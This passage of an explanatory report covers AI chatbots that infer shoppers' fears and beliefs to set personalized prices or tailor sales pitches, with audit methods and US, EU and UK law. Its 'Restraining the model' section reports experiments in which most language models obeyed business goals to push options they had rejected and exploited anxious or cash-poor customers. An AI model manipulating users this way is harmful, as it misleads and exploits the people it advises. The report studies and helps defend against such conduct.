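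4. Run other pairs in which both accounts say the same thing, to measure noise.
5. Repeat with several types of customer.

Random price tests affect both groups equally on average, but they make a real difference harder to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d dollars at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly 16 × σ² / d² accounts in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the prices. Matching accounts in pairs may reduce this number. If the standard deviation is $10 and the store charges distrustful customers $3 more, the auditor needs about 178 accounts per group. If the store adds the $3 for only one type of customer in ten, the average difference falls to 30 cents and the auditor needs 100 times as many accounts. Checking the price 178 times from one account wouldn't help much, because a store may assign each account to a test price and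 keep it there.

The chatbot's randomness also complicates the audit, because the same question can lead to different conversations. A remark about distrust may lead the chatbot to recommend a different filter. The auditor should therefore ask for the price of one specific filter model and treat changes in recommendations as possible steering.

An auditor could study how a store treats established customers by asking them to donate their chats and receipts, but those conversations are private and differ in so many ways that it would be hard to tell why prices varied. If the auditor created hundreds of new accounts to ask about the same product, the store might recognize them and show them all the standard price.

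Regulators, journalists and consumer groups have the best reasons to pay for audits, and AI agents make audits cheaper. The tool in *Why am I seeing this* (2024) lets ordinary people create personas that differ in one trait, such as income, and send them to a website repeatedly. An honest store might also commission an audit to reassure customers, but it would need an auditor it couldn't pressure.

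### Restraining the model

A business can secretly break a written rule, such as OpenAI's restriction on inferring sensitive attributes. A model that refused to manipulate customers would protect them even then. Getting a model to refuse is difficult because developers train models to put a business's instructions ahead of the user's.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models advise customers when a business goal conflicts with what the models would otherwise recommend. The researchers first asked 15 models to choose between two options in everyday situations, then told each model to promote the option it had rejected. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a business goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it used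 her lack of money as a reason to take it.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option the business wanted. The nine open models did so in 14% of replies when given no goal and in 54% when given one. The rate rose to 69% when the prompt also included points for success and an instruction to consider what the customer believes, wants and fears. Google's Gemini models followed a plain instruction in 87% to 91% of replies. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol never exceeded 2.1%, which shows that a developer can build a model that mostly refuses.

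To test whether models exploited vulnerable customers, the researchers compared messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." With the open models, a business goal raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for those who weren't anxious. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

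A general instruction to make money may also weaken a model's judgment. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested eight models and found that such an instruction made them more permissive and less likely to recommend taking a problem to the company's board.

These experiments don't measure whether models refuse to infer political or moral beliefs for a business. GPT-4o and Llama named people's political parties when Lee and colleagues asked them to, so at least older models seem willing. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test messages tailored to beliefs, though a frightened parent who distrusts her water supply resembles their anxious customers.

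A browser extension or the customer's own agent could watch for manipulation that the model doesn't refuse to produce. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognized exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, compared with an average of at most 62% for language models without special training. Half the replies in their tests were exploitative. If only 5% were, and the detector was equally accurate on exploitative and non-exploitative replies, about five out of six warnings would be false. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training.

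Developers have mixed incentives to make models refuse. Businesses pay for models that follow instructions, and a store that dislikes one company's limits can switch to another or run an open model on its own computers. But a developer that also offers an assistant to the public has a reputation to protect, and honest businesses may prefer a model that won't expose them to complaints.

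## Laws on personalized prices

Whether a store may charge a customer more because of her beliefs depends mostly on where she lives and what she is buying. Suppose a store's chatbot normally quotes $130 for a water filter, but quotes $150 to a shopper after inferring from her messages that she fears her tap water. A more cautious store might quote everyone $150 and offer $20 off to customers who seem unworried. The shopper would pay $150 at either store, but a law against surcharges might cover only the first store's pricing.

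The law's effect also depends on whether its definition of personal data includes an estimate drawn from conversation, and on whom it holds responsible. The store sets the price, but another company may have built the chatbot or supplied the estimate.

### Deception and unfairness under federal law

The United States has no federal ban on personalized pricing. The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning it would probably affect her decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

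In the policy statement it proposed on August 19, 2026, the FTC argues that secret personalized pricing can be both deceptive and unfair. People reasonably expect the price on a shelf or a product page to be the one anybody else would see at that moment. A store that lets the shopper believe this about her $150 quote misleads her by omission, and the omission is material because she might otherwise have gone elsewhere. The practice may also be unfair because she can't avoid a surcharge she doesn't know about, and the store could provide any benefits of personalized prices without hiding the personalization.

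A chatbot's quote is a harder case than a shelf price, because someone who chats with a seller may expect to bargain, and the FTC accepts that personalized prices are normal in some markets. The store that quotes everyone $150 can also argue that its list price is the same for everybody and only the discounts are personal. But if its chatbot gives most people the discount, a shopper who thinks $150 is the usual price is still mistaken about something that matters to her.

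The statement doesn't limit personal data to facts that a customer has supplied. It says personalized prices are based on an analysis of her data and the "resulting conclusions," including estimates of what she would pay, so an inferred fear should count. In one example, a store charges a customer more for security cameras because court filings show she was recently the victim of a crime. In another, a grocer charges a household with several children more for milk. In both, as with the filter, the seller has found a sign that the customer badly needs the product.

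When customers wouldn't expect personalized prices, the FTC wants businesses to disclose that the price is personalized, what it is based on, and what types of data were used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. An adequate notice for the shopper might read, "We set this price by estimating what you would pay, based on what you told us about your water." Few stores would want to say that, so the policy could discourage the practice without banning it.

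The FTC points to similar rules for credit and insurance. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that charges someone more because of her credit report has to tell her, and she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. A notice about the filter would similarly let the shopper explain that she was joking about the water company.

Section 5 could apply to companies other than the store. The FTC warns that a business may break the law if it collects, uses or discloses personal data for personalized pricing without adequate notice or consent, or if it sets prices using other companies' data without checking that customers agreed to that use. A chatbot company could therefore be liable for selling estimates of its users' fears without adequate notice or consent, and a store could be liable for setting prices with those estimates without checking that the users had agreed.

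The FTC's power is limited, however. The statement concedes that Congress hasn't authorized the agency to ban personalized pricing outright, and it takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personalized price could still be unfair. The statement wouldn't bind companies or the FTC. The agency would have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

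The statement also appears to still be a proposal. MediaPost reported in September that NetChoice, the trade group for internet companies, had asked the FTC to withdraw it.

### New York's disclosure law

Since November 10, 2025, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required businesses to display a notice beside any price they show a consumer if an algorithm set it using her personal data. The notice must read: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

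The law defines personal data broadly, according to the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026), as any data that identifies a particular consumer or device or could reasonably be linked to one, even indirectly. A chatbot's guess about a shopper's fears would seem to qualify if the store attaches it to her account or phone.

She learns much less from the notice than she would from the FTC's version. It omits what data the store used and whether her price is higher or lower than other people's. In the store that quotes everyone $150 first, the unworried customers would see the notice beside their $130 price, and she might not see one. The store could argue that no algorithm had set its list price. The state could reply that the algorithm used her data to deny her a discount, but the wording of the law doesn't clearly settle the point.

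The law exempts insurers, many financial institutions, and offers that give subscribers a lower price than their existing contracts. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and must first send the business a letter telling it to stop. If the violation continues, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, arguing that the required notice violated its members' First Amendment right to free speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case, as Stempel reported for Reuters. He applied a lenient standard that American courts use for laws that make businesses disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information. The state argues that the notice meets this standard because it only tells customers that the store uses algorithmic pricing.

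The federation appealed. WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), a summary of a legal group's brief supporting the retailers, calls the disclaimer "ominous" and contends New York never showed that such offers harm the public. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, filed a brief defending the law. The retailers' side has a point about the wording, because a customer who sees the notice beside a discounted price can't tell that the price was lowered for her and may turn down a good deal.

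### Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey

Three states have gone beyond requiring notices and restricted personalized prices. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a comparison of state laws by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, shows how much the laws differ in what they cover.

| Law | Sellers and goods | Discounts it allows | Does it cover the water filter? | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Untaxed food from large food stores and delivery services | Certain promotions, loyalty programs and offers to keep customers | No | October 1, 2026 |
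| Connecticut | Ban for retail sellers and delivery services; notice for other online sellers | Specified discounts, loyalty programs and offers to win or keep customers | Yes, if the store counts as a retail seller | July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries, including household and pet supplies | Public discounts offered on the same terms to all who qualify; loyalty programs | Probably not | August 1, 2027 |
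| New York's pending ban | Nearly all consumer goods and services | Loyalty programs, self-declared groups and discounts based on past purchases | Yes | 180 days after becoming law |

Maryland's law forbids a store to use a customer's personal data to set a higher price for that customer specifically. It doesn't apply to filters, but it would apply if a large supermarket's chatbot charged a parent more for untaxed baby food because she had told it she feared pesticides. An earlier version of the bill also covered higher prices for a "group of consumers," but the final version doesn't. A supermarket that charged every worried parent the same extra dollar could therefore argue that it had set the price for a group rather than for an individual.

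A separate Maryland rule covers data that reveals, even by implication, a characteristic protected by discrimination law, such as religion. The same businesses can't use such data in a way that denies a customer an advantage others receive. A supermarket that inferred a customer's religion from her questions about food and withheld a discount because of it could break this rule, even without raising a price. Fear of pesticides is not a protected characteristic, so the rule would not protect the worried parent.

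Connecticut and New Jersey both cover prices for groups as well as individuals, so a store wouldn't be exempt if it sorted customers into worried and unworried groups. Connecticut's law applies to data a seller obtains directly or indirectly through technology, which seems broad enough to cover data from a chat. Where the law requires a notice instead of a ban, the notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Unlike New York's notice, it discloses that the customer is paying more, and a seller doesn't have to show it beside a discounted price.

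New Jersey's law also covers prices that an automated system only recommends, so a manager who approved each of the chatbot's suggestions would still break it. A grocer that uses personal data to give a permitted discount can't use the same data for another purpose without the customer's consent. That could stop a store from using data collected for a loyalty discount to work out who is likely to pay full price for other things.

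Enforcement differs too. Maryland's consumer protection office must give a business 45 days to correct a violation, and can't take action if the business does so in time. Customers can't sue under the law themselves. New Jersey treats a violation as consumer fraud, which can lead to triple damages.

California's algorithmic pricing law, in effect since January 1, 2026, restricts software that uses competitors' data to influence prices, as RealPage's rent software did. It doesn't cover the filter store's chatbot, because the chatbot uses the customer's own words.

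### New York's pending ban

New York's legislature passed a much broader bill, the One Fair Price Act, on June 4, 2026, which would replace the state's disclosure requirement with a ban on personalized prices. *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (Godoy, 2026) called it the strongest move yet by a state against the practice.

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) bans using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. The ban applies whether a customer's data raises or lowers her price. A $150 quote to the worried shopper would violate it, and so would a $130 offer to unworried customers, unless the lower price qualified as a "bona fide custom discount."

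Such discounts must follow strict rules. A store can reward members of a loyalty program on terms it has made public. It can give discounts to broad groups such as teachers, veterans and older people, but customers must identify themselves as members, and the store can't infer it. It can also base a discount on what someone has bought from it before, if it doesn't combine those records with other personal data. Everyone who meets the stated conditions must get the same offer. The store could announce a discount for people who trust their tap water, but then every customer would claim to trust it.

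The ban also applies to service providers, which are companies that act on a store's behalf. A provider is liable only if it shows "reckless disregard" of the store's illegal conduct. A company that rents a general language model to thousands of shops might not know how any of them sets prices, but one that sold a tool for estimating how much frightened customers will pay would find it much harder to claim ignorance. The bill also forbids businesses to collect or share personal data for surveillance pricing, so the state could act against a store that recorded the shopper's fear for that purpose, even if it had not yet quoted her a price.

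The maximum penalty would rise to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and the attorney general would no longer have to send a warning letter first. If a court counted every quote as a separate violation, 1,000 illegal quotes could cost a store almost $20 million, compared with at most $1 million under the current law. The court would also order compensation for customers where appropriate. Insurance, and prices based on a credit report, would be exempt.

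Governor Kathy Hochul was still considering the bill on November 19 (Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). On December 1, the state's Business Council was still urging her to veto it (Bolt (2026), in *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*). If she signed it at the end of December, it would take effect in late June 2027. She could sign it on the condition that the legislature amends it in January, so the final rules may differ from the text that passed.

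New York City may also have its own ban. The City Council overwhelmingly approved one on November 12, making New York the second American city to prohibit the practice, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. Council speaker Julie Menin sponsored the ban and rejected objections from companies such as Uber (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). Before the vote, Greenberg Traurig wrote that the measure would apply to anyone who sells, leases or rents goods or services, online or in person.

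### Free speech and pricing algorithms

Bans may be harder to defend in court than disclosure requirements. On September 29, 2026, in a challenge brought by RealPage, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a state law that barred landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of certain software. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge held the software's recommendations to be commercial speech even though no person writes them. The state must therefore show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goals, a more demanding test than the one Rakoff applied to the disclosure law.

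Devlin, a lawyer, thinks the One Fair Price Act is among the laws most exposed to this reasoning. The risk is probably greatest where a law stops an outside company from recommending a price to a store. When the store's own chatbot charges the shopper $150, the state can argue that the law regulates the store's conduct rather than speech. The RealPage decision is preliminary and concerns alleged coordination between landlords. The judge called it a "close call."

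### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since May 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell a consumer before she buys if they personalized the price through automated decision-making. The rule doesn't cover dynamic pricing. Sellers must disclose that the price is personalized but not why, so the filter store wouldn't have to mention the shopper's fear. As in New York, it is unclear whether a customer who pays the list price should get a notice when an algorithm has decided not to offer her a discount.

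European law is clearer about inferences. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's highest court has held that this can include opinions and assessments about someone. If a store concludes that a customer it can identify fears her water is unsafe, that conclusion is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong. She can ask the store for a copy and have any errors corrected.

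The GDPR also limits decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Charging someone an extra $20 for a filter probably doesn't meet that test, but European regulators have suggested that a price high enough to shut someone out of a service could. Even then, a seller can automate the decision if the customer explicitly consents or if the seller can show that automating it is necessary for the contract.

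The limits can apply to the company that supplies an estimate as well as to the one that uses it. In a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the score strongly influenced lenders' decisions. The same reasoning might apply to an assistant's maker that sold willingness-to-pay scores, if stores relied heavily on them and the prices had serious enough effects.

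The United Kingdom had left the EU before the price disclosure rule took effect, and didn't copy it. Its general consumer law bans misleading omissions, so a regulator could argue, much like the FTC, that hiding the fact that a price is personalized misleads buyers. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, a far larger threat to a big retailer than New York's penalties for a few violations would be. Britain has loosened its limits on automated decisions, but kept stricter rules for decisions that use sensitive data such as political opinions.

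The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would deal with unfair personalization, among other subjects, and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so new duties for sellers are unlikely to apply for some time.

### Would bans end discounts?

Retailers mainly argue against bans on the grounds that customers would lose discounts. The Business Council of New York State (2026) gives the example of a shopper who leaves a winter coat in her online cart and is offered an extra 10% off the following week. The council argues that New York's bill would ban this offer because it uses personal data and an algorithm to lower the price for one person.

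That argument was about an earlier version of the bill. The version that passed lets a store promote a generally available discount to win a customer back, so it could send the shopper a code that anyone can use. The bill also permits discounts based on past purchases, but she left the coat in her cart without buying it, so a 10% discount for her alone still seems illegal. Attorney General Letitia James's office, which helped write the bill, disputes the council's interpretation, according to Clark.

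James's case for the bill is mainly about trust. In a statement quoted by Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), she said that shoppers would know their price didn't depend on their browsing history, income, race or zip code. That benefit doesn't depend on prices falling. Customers could also talk to a store's chatbot without worrying that an honest answer would cost them money, which matters most when they need advice.

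The effect of a ban depends on which customers the store could otherwise recognize, so neither side is right in every market. In the earlier example of 18 customers, if the store could recognize only the six who value the filter at $50, a ban would deprive them of their discounted filters and save nobody any money. If it could recognize only the six who value the filter most and kept the others' price at $100, a ban would save each of those six $50.

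A store can often get around a law that bans personalized surcharges but allows personalized discounts. If it knew the most that each of the 18 customers would pay, it could list the filter at $150, offer six people a third off and another six two-thirds off, and collect that maximum from everyone without charging anyone more than the list price. To prevent this, a law has to restrict personalized discounts too. New York's bill does, which is why it threatens some discounts that customers like.

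Evidence from real data is also mixed. In Dubé and Misra's ZipRecruiter study, personalized prices helped most customers but left customers as a whole worse off, and a price cap removed nearly all of that loss. A cap might therefore be a better compromise than banning only surcharges, but regulators would have to choose a suitable cap for each product, and people could still object to companies inferring their beliefs.

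Many consumer advocates consider disclosure inadequate. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026), about a comment that several groups filed with the FTC, states this position in its title. EPIC and other groups have urged the FTC to treat surveillance pricing itself as unfair. A notice helps a shopper only if she can find another seller or change what the store knows about her. If every store personalizes its prices, or she needs the product immediately, she may learn that she is paying more and still have no better choice.

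### Do price notices change behavior?

There is little direct evidence on whether these notices change what people buy. The FTC cites a 2020 study by Anna Priester and colleagues, who found that people considered prices less fair when sellers based them on data about individuals rather than broad customer groups. It also cites a 2004 article by Lan Xia and colleagues, who argued that buyers who feel unfairly treated may complain, ask for a refund or leave. These papers suggest that a notice could annoy customers, but they don't show how many would refuse to buy or find a better price.

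The bookshop experiment gives some reason to doubt that labels work, since labels and a warning produced only a small and statistically uncertain drop in how often readers chose sponsored books. But a label about a raised price may have a stronger effect than one about sponsorship, because it immediately gives the customer a reason to look elsewhere. Readers in the bookshop experiment had to work out that the chatbot's praise was biased.

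Notices may also affect sellers. A store that expects a notice to anger customers may stop personalizing prices, or at least stop using data that would be embarrassing to disclose, so a notice could work even if hardly anyone saw it. However, New York's wording is the same whether a store uses a customer's postcode or her fear for her children, so it gives stores no particular reason to avoid using the fear, while the FTC's proposed disclosures would give them one.

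Connecticut's notice could provide better evidence once it appears in July 2027. If New York's law is still in force then, researchers could compare how customers of the same online seller react to Connecticut's notice that their price has gone up and to New York's, which mentions only an algorithm. Connecticut's sellers can leave the notice off discounted prices, so researchers would need to account for customers there seeing it only beside raised prices.

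## Laws on inferring beliefs and on manipulative selling

A store that charges everyone $130 for a water filter doesn't break laws on personalized prices, but it may break other laws by inferring what a customer believes or by how it uses that belief to sell to her.

Suppose the store's chatbot has worked out that the shopper fears her tap water and distrusts the water authority. It could truthfully tell her that the filter removes lead. It could warn her that the water will probably make her children ill, although the town's tests show it is safe. Or it could say that independent families don't rely on the government for clean water.

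### Beliefs as sensitive data in Europe

The GDPR treats political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs as "special categories" of personal data, along with health, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Article 9 forbids companies to process such data unless an exception applies. According to Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023), the exceptions most relevant to businesses are explicit consent and data that a person has "manifestly made public." A store may use a customer's address because it has to deliver her order, but Article 9 has no similar exception for her politics.

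The EU's highest court has applied Article 9 of the GDPR to data that reveals sensitive information only indirectly. The 2022 case (C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online. These named each official's spouse or partner, so a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that the court extended Article 9 to any data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, including political views. Mondaq's *CJEU scope of special category personal data* explains that the article applies even if someone has to deduce the information or cross-reference several sources. A language model that guesses a customer's politics from her messages is making this kind of deduction.

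In a 2023 case (C-252/21), the court considered how Facebook tracked users on other websites and linked the results to their accounts. It ruled that this counts as processing special-category data whenever it allows sensitive information to be revealed (FRA, *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, 2023). The court added that this applies even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't looking for it. A store that wrongly labels a customer a libertarian has therefore still processed data about her political opinions.

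Under the same ruling, the exception for public data is narrow. People who type something into a website make it public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand to share it with an unlimited number of people. A shopper who complains to a store's chatbot about the water authority hasn't made that choice. She could consent to the store inferring her politics, but the store would have to ask clearly, and few shoppers would have much reason to agree.

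### Is fear of tap water a sensitive belief?

The belief that tap water contains lead is about pipes, so it is not a political opinion, and calling it philosophical would be a stretch. The store can probably treat it as ordinary personal data, which it still needs a lawful reason to use. Distrust of a public authority is closer to a political opinion, and a guess about how the shopper votes clearly counts as one.

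Moral beliefs are harder to classify. British employment tribunals have accepted ethical veganism and a belief in man-made climate change as philosophical beliefs under discrimination law. A customer's belief that she must never buy from sweatshops might also qualify. The shopper's belief that she should protect her children probably wouldn't, since almost every parent shares it.

But an ordinary factual belief might become sensitive because it is a clue to something else. If fear of tap water is much more common among one party's supporters, a remark about lead could indirectly reveal the shopper's politics. Taken literally, this reasoning would also cover her choice of car and taste in music. Truth on the Market notes that the court gave little guidance on the limits of this reasoning and left the question to national courts.

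Being unsure of its guess may not protect the store. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the same court treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying them for someone else. A store would be safest if its chatbot answered questions about lead without drawing or storing any conclusion about the customer's politics.

The law also limits the use of data that isn't sensitive. Chrysostomides' *Data protection judgment in Case C-446/21* describes another 2024 ruling, in which the court held that a social network must limit how long it uses personal data for targeted advertising and which types it uses. A store that kept every chat indefinitely to improve its sales pitches could face the same objection.

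### Advertising rules and the 2026 amendments

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special-category data. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for consent. A large marketplace therefore couldn't be paid to advertise a filter to people it had profiled as distrusting the government. The ban probably doesn't cover a store whose own chatbot promotes its own goods, because the store isn't a platform for other people's content and nobody is paying it to advertise.

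A separate EU regulation, which has applied since October 2025, restricts targeting in political advertising. Advertisers need explicit consent to use personal data to target political ads, and they can't use special-category data to profile people at all. The regulation wouldn't normally apply to a chatbot that tells a shopper government can't be trusted with water, because the message advertises a filter. It might apply if the chatbot also urged the shopper to vote against the town's water bond.

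The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's political opinions. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that, under the European Commission's guidelines on a separate ban on emotion recognition, written text is not biometric data but the way a person types can be. By the same reasoning, the ban on inferring political opinions would not cover a chatbot that reads a shopper's words. It would be more likely to cover a voice assistant that guessed her politics from her accent.

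EU institutions have spent much of 2026 negotiating changes to these laws. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes an early leaked draft that would have protected only data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. A political opinion inferred from browsing history would have lost its protection, while a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have kept it. The Commission left that change out of the proposal it published in November 2025.

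The EU member states agreed on their own version of the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it keeps the existing definition of personal data but would let developers train AI models on some sensitive data, with safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the GDPR hasn't changed.

The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text would presume companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI." That could make it easier for a store to justify recording a customer's fear of tap water. But recording a political opinion would still require an exception under Article 9. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a new exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets, which is different from a deliberate guess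 about a customer.

### American privacy laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law. State laws differ from the GDPR mainly in leaving political opinions off their lists of sensitive data, as a comparison with four of them shows:

| Law | Political opinions on the sensitive list | Religious beliefs on the list | Main rule for sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, with philosophical beliefs | Explicit consent or another exception |
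| California | No | Yes, with philosophical beliefs | Customers can limit its use |
| Virginia | No | Yes | Consent |
| Colorado | No | Yes, including inferences | Consent, with a narrow exception for some inferences |
| Maryland | No | Yes | Only if strictly necessary for what the customer requested; no sales |

Political inferences still have some protection as ordinary personal data. California's definition includes inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological tendencies. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that customers can ask to see these inferences, even if the business generated them itself. The shopper could therefore ask a large store whether it had recorded her as distrustful.

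State laws also let people opt out of targeted advertising, but typically define it as advertising based on their activity across different companies' websites. Advertising based only on what a customer has told a store's own chatbot would fall outside that definition.

The FTC can sometimes act in cases the state lists don't cover. In December 2024, it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences about people's political activities, religious views and health, which the company had drawn from their phones' locations. The FTC would have a weaker case against a store that used its customers' messages to write a sales pitch, because customers know that the store reads what they send it.

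### Can a store treat customers differently because of their politics?

In most of the United States, a business can legally treat customers differently because of their politics. Laws on "public accommodations," meaning businesses open to the public, forbid certain kinds of discrimination against customers. The federal law covers race, color, religion and national origin but not politics (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Can Places of Public Accommodation Exclude People Based on Their Politics?*). It also applies only to certain places, such as hotels, restaurants and theaters (*Discrimination-Free Zones and Free-to-Discriminate Zones*), so it wouldn't cover most shops.

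Some local laws go further. Volokh, in *Bans on Political Discrimination in Places of Public Accommodation and Housing*, surveyed them as of 2021:

- Washington, D.C., protects party membership, but not political beliefs in general.
- Seattle protects "political ideology," which includes beliefs about the conduct of government. Madison in Wisconsin and Ann Arbor in Michigan have similarly broad rules.
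- Three Maryland counties with more than a fifth of the state's population protect opinions about government.
- Puerto Rico protects "political ideas" and makes discrimination a crime as well as grounds for a lawsuit.
- California's Supreme Court has suggested that the state's general ban on arbitrary discrimination covers political affiliation, but it didn't need to decide the point, and two later federal trial courts took the opposite view.

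Under the broader laws, the shopper's distrust of her water authority could count as a protected opinion. Seattle's civil rights office has accepted that a belief in government use of renewable energy might be covered, and a belief about who should run the water supply seems similar. Under the D.C. law, she would have to show that the store had reacted to her political party.

Some of these laws may not cover online stores. In a case against Google, a federal court held that D.C.'s ban applies only to physical places. A chatbot probably also isn't discriminating if it gives customers different arguments for the same filter at the same price. A customer would have a stronger case if the chatbot hid a product or withheld a discount because of her politics.

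### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain kinds of manipulation outright. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques has four conditions, all of which must be met:

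1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

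There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

One of the Commission's examples, which resembles belief-based selling, is a system that tailors "highly persuasive messages based on an individual's personal data" and influences the person's choices to the point of significant harm. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, which a chatbot could learn from its training data or from a reward for making sales.

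However, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Its guidelines are not binding, and courts may disagree with them. DLA Piper reports that the guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion," which may appeal to emotion as well as reason as long as it explains what the system is trying to do. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) points out that the act doesn't treat AI-based advertising as harmful in itself if it complies with other laws.

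Most sales would probably not meet the harm condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the factors the Commission considers, including how severe and widespread the harm is, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the people affected are. If the shopper pays $130 for a filter whose only benefit is better-tasting tea, worth $40 to her, her $90 loss is unlikely to count as significant harm, particularly if she can return the filter. Selling a $4,000 treatment system to a family with no savings might count. If a chatbot misled 10,000 customers out of $90 each, a regulator could point to a total loss of $900,000, but it isn't clear that many small losses add up to significant harm under the act.

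Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. Being a frightened parent isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, so if the chatbot exploited the shopper's fear, an authority would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques or show that the chatbot had targeted her because she was poor.

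The 2026 amendments to the act didn't lower these thresholds. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new bans concern sexual content, and most of the act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Those duties require a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious, but they don't require it to reveal what it has inferred about a customer or what it has been told to sell.

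### Misleading and aggressive selling

Ordinary consumer law is likely to matter more because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling. A regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer decide something about a purchase that she wouldn't have decided otherwise. If a practice targets a particular group, the test is its effect on an average member of that group.

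This test works better for an advertisement shown to thousands of people than for a conversation written for one. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the average consumer's perspective may not help when an AI system sends highly personalized messages. A regulator could define the group as parents who fear their tap water, but the chatbot may have responded to something much more specific.

The directive also bans some practices in all circumstances, including materially inaccurate claims about the risk to the "personal security" of a consumer or her family if she doesn't buy the product. A home alarm company that invents a wave of burglaries would clearly violate this ban. A regulator could argue that the ban also covers a filter company that invents a danger to children, though a court might read "security" more narrowly.

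The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules, including the ban on false claims about personal security. It covers more kinds of vulnerability than the AI Act, including vulnerability due to people's credulity or circumstances. A parent frightened by news of contamination might qualify as vulnerable. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans.

In the United States, the FTC's ban on deception covers false claims and half-truths, and companies need sound scientific evidence for claims about health and safety. The ban also covers hidden advertising. If people think a recommendation is independent when a seller has paid for it, failing to disclose the payment can be deceptive even if every statement about the product is true. FTC staff warned in 2023 that people should know when a chatbot is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

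An undisclosed sponsor is therefore a larger legal problem for a general assistant than for a store's own chatbot. Customers expect the store to promote its filters, though they may not expect it to favor the brand that pays it most. The version of the bookshop chatbot described earlier that hid its promotion of sponsored books from readers would be hard to defend if a real company used it.

### The three pitches

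Applied to the filter, these laws sometimes allow the inference but not the message, and sometimes the reverse.

| Pitch | The inference in the EU | The message in the EU and UK | The message in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This filter removes lead" | Probably ordinary data | Lawful, unless it misleads by implication | Lawful, unless it misleads by implication |
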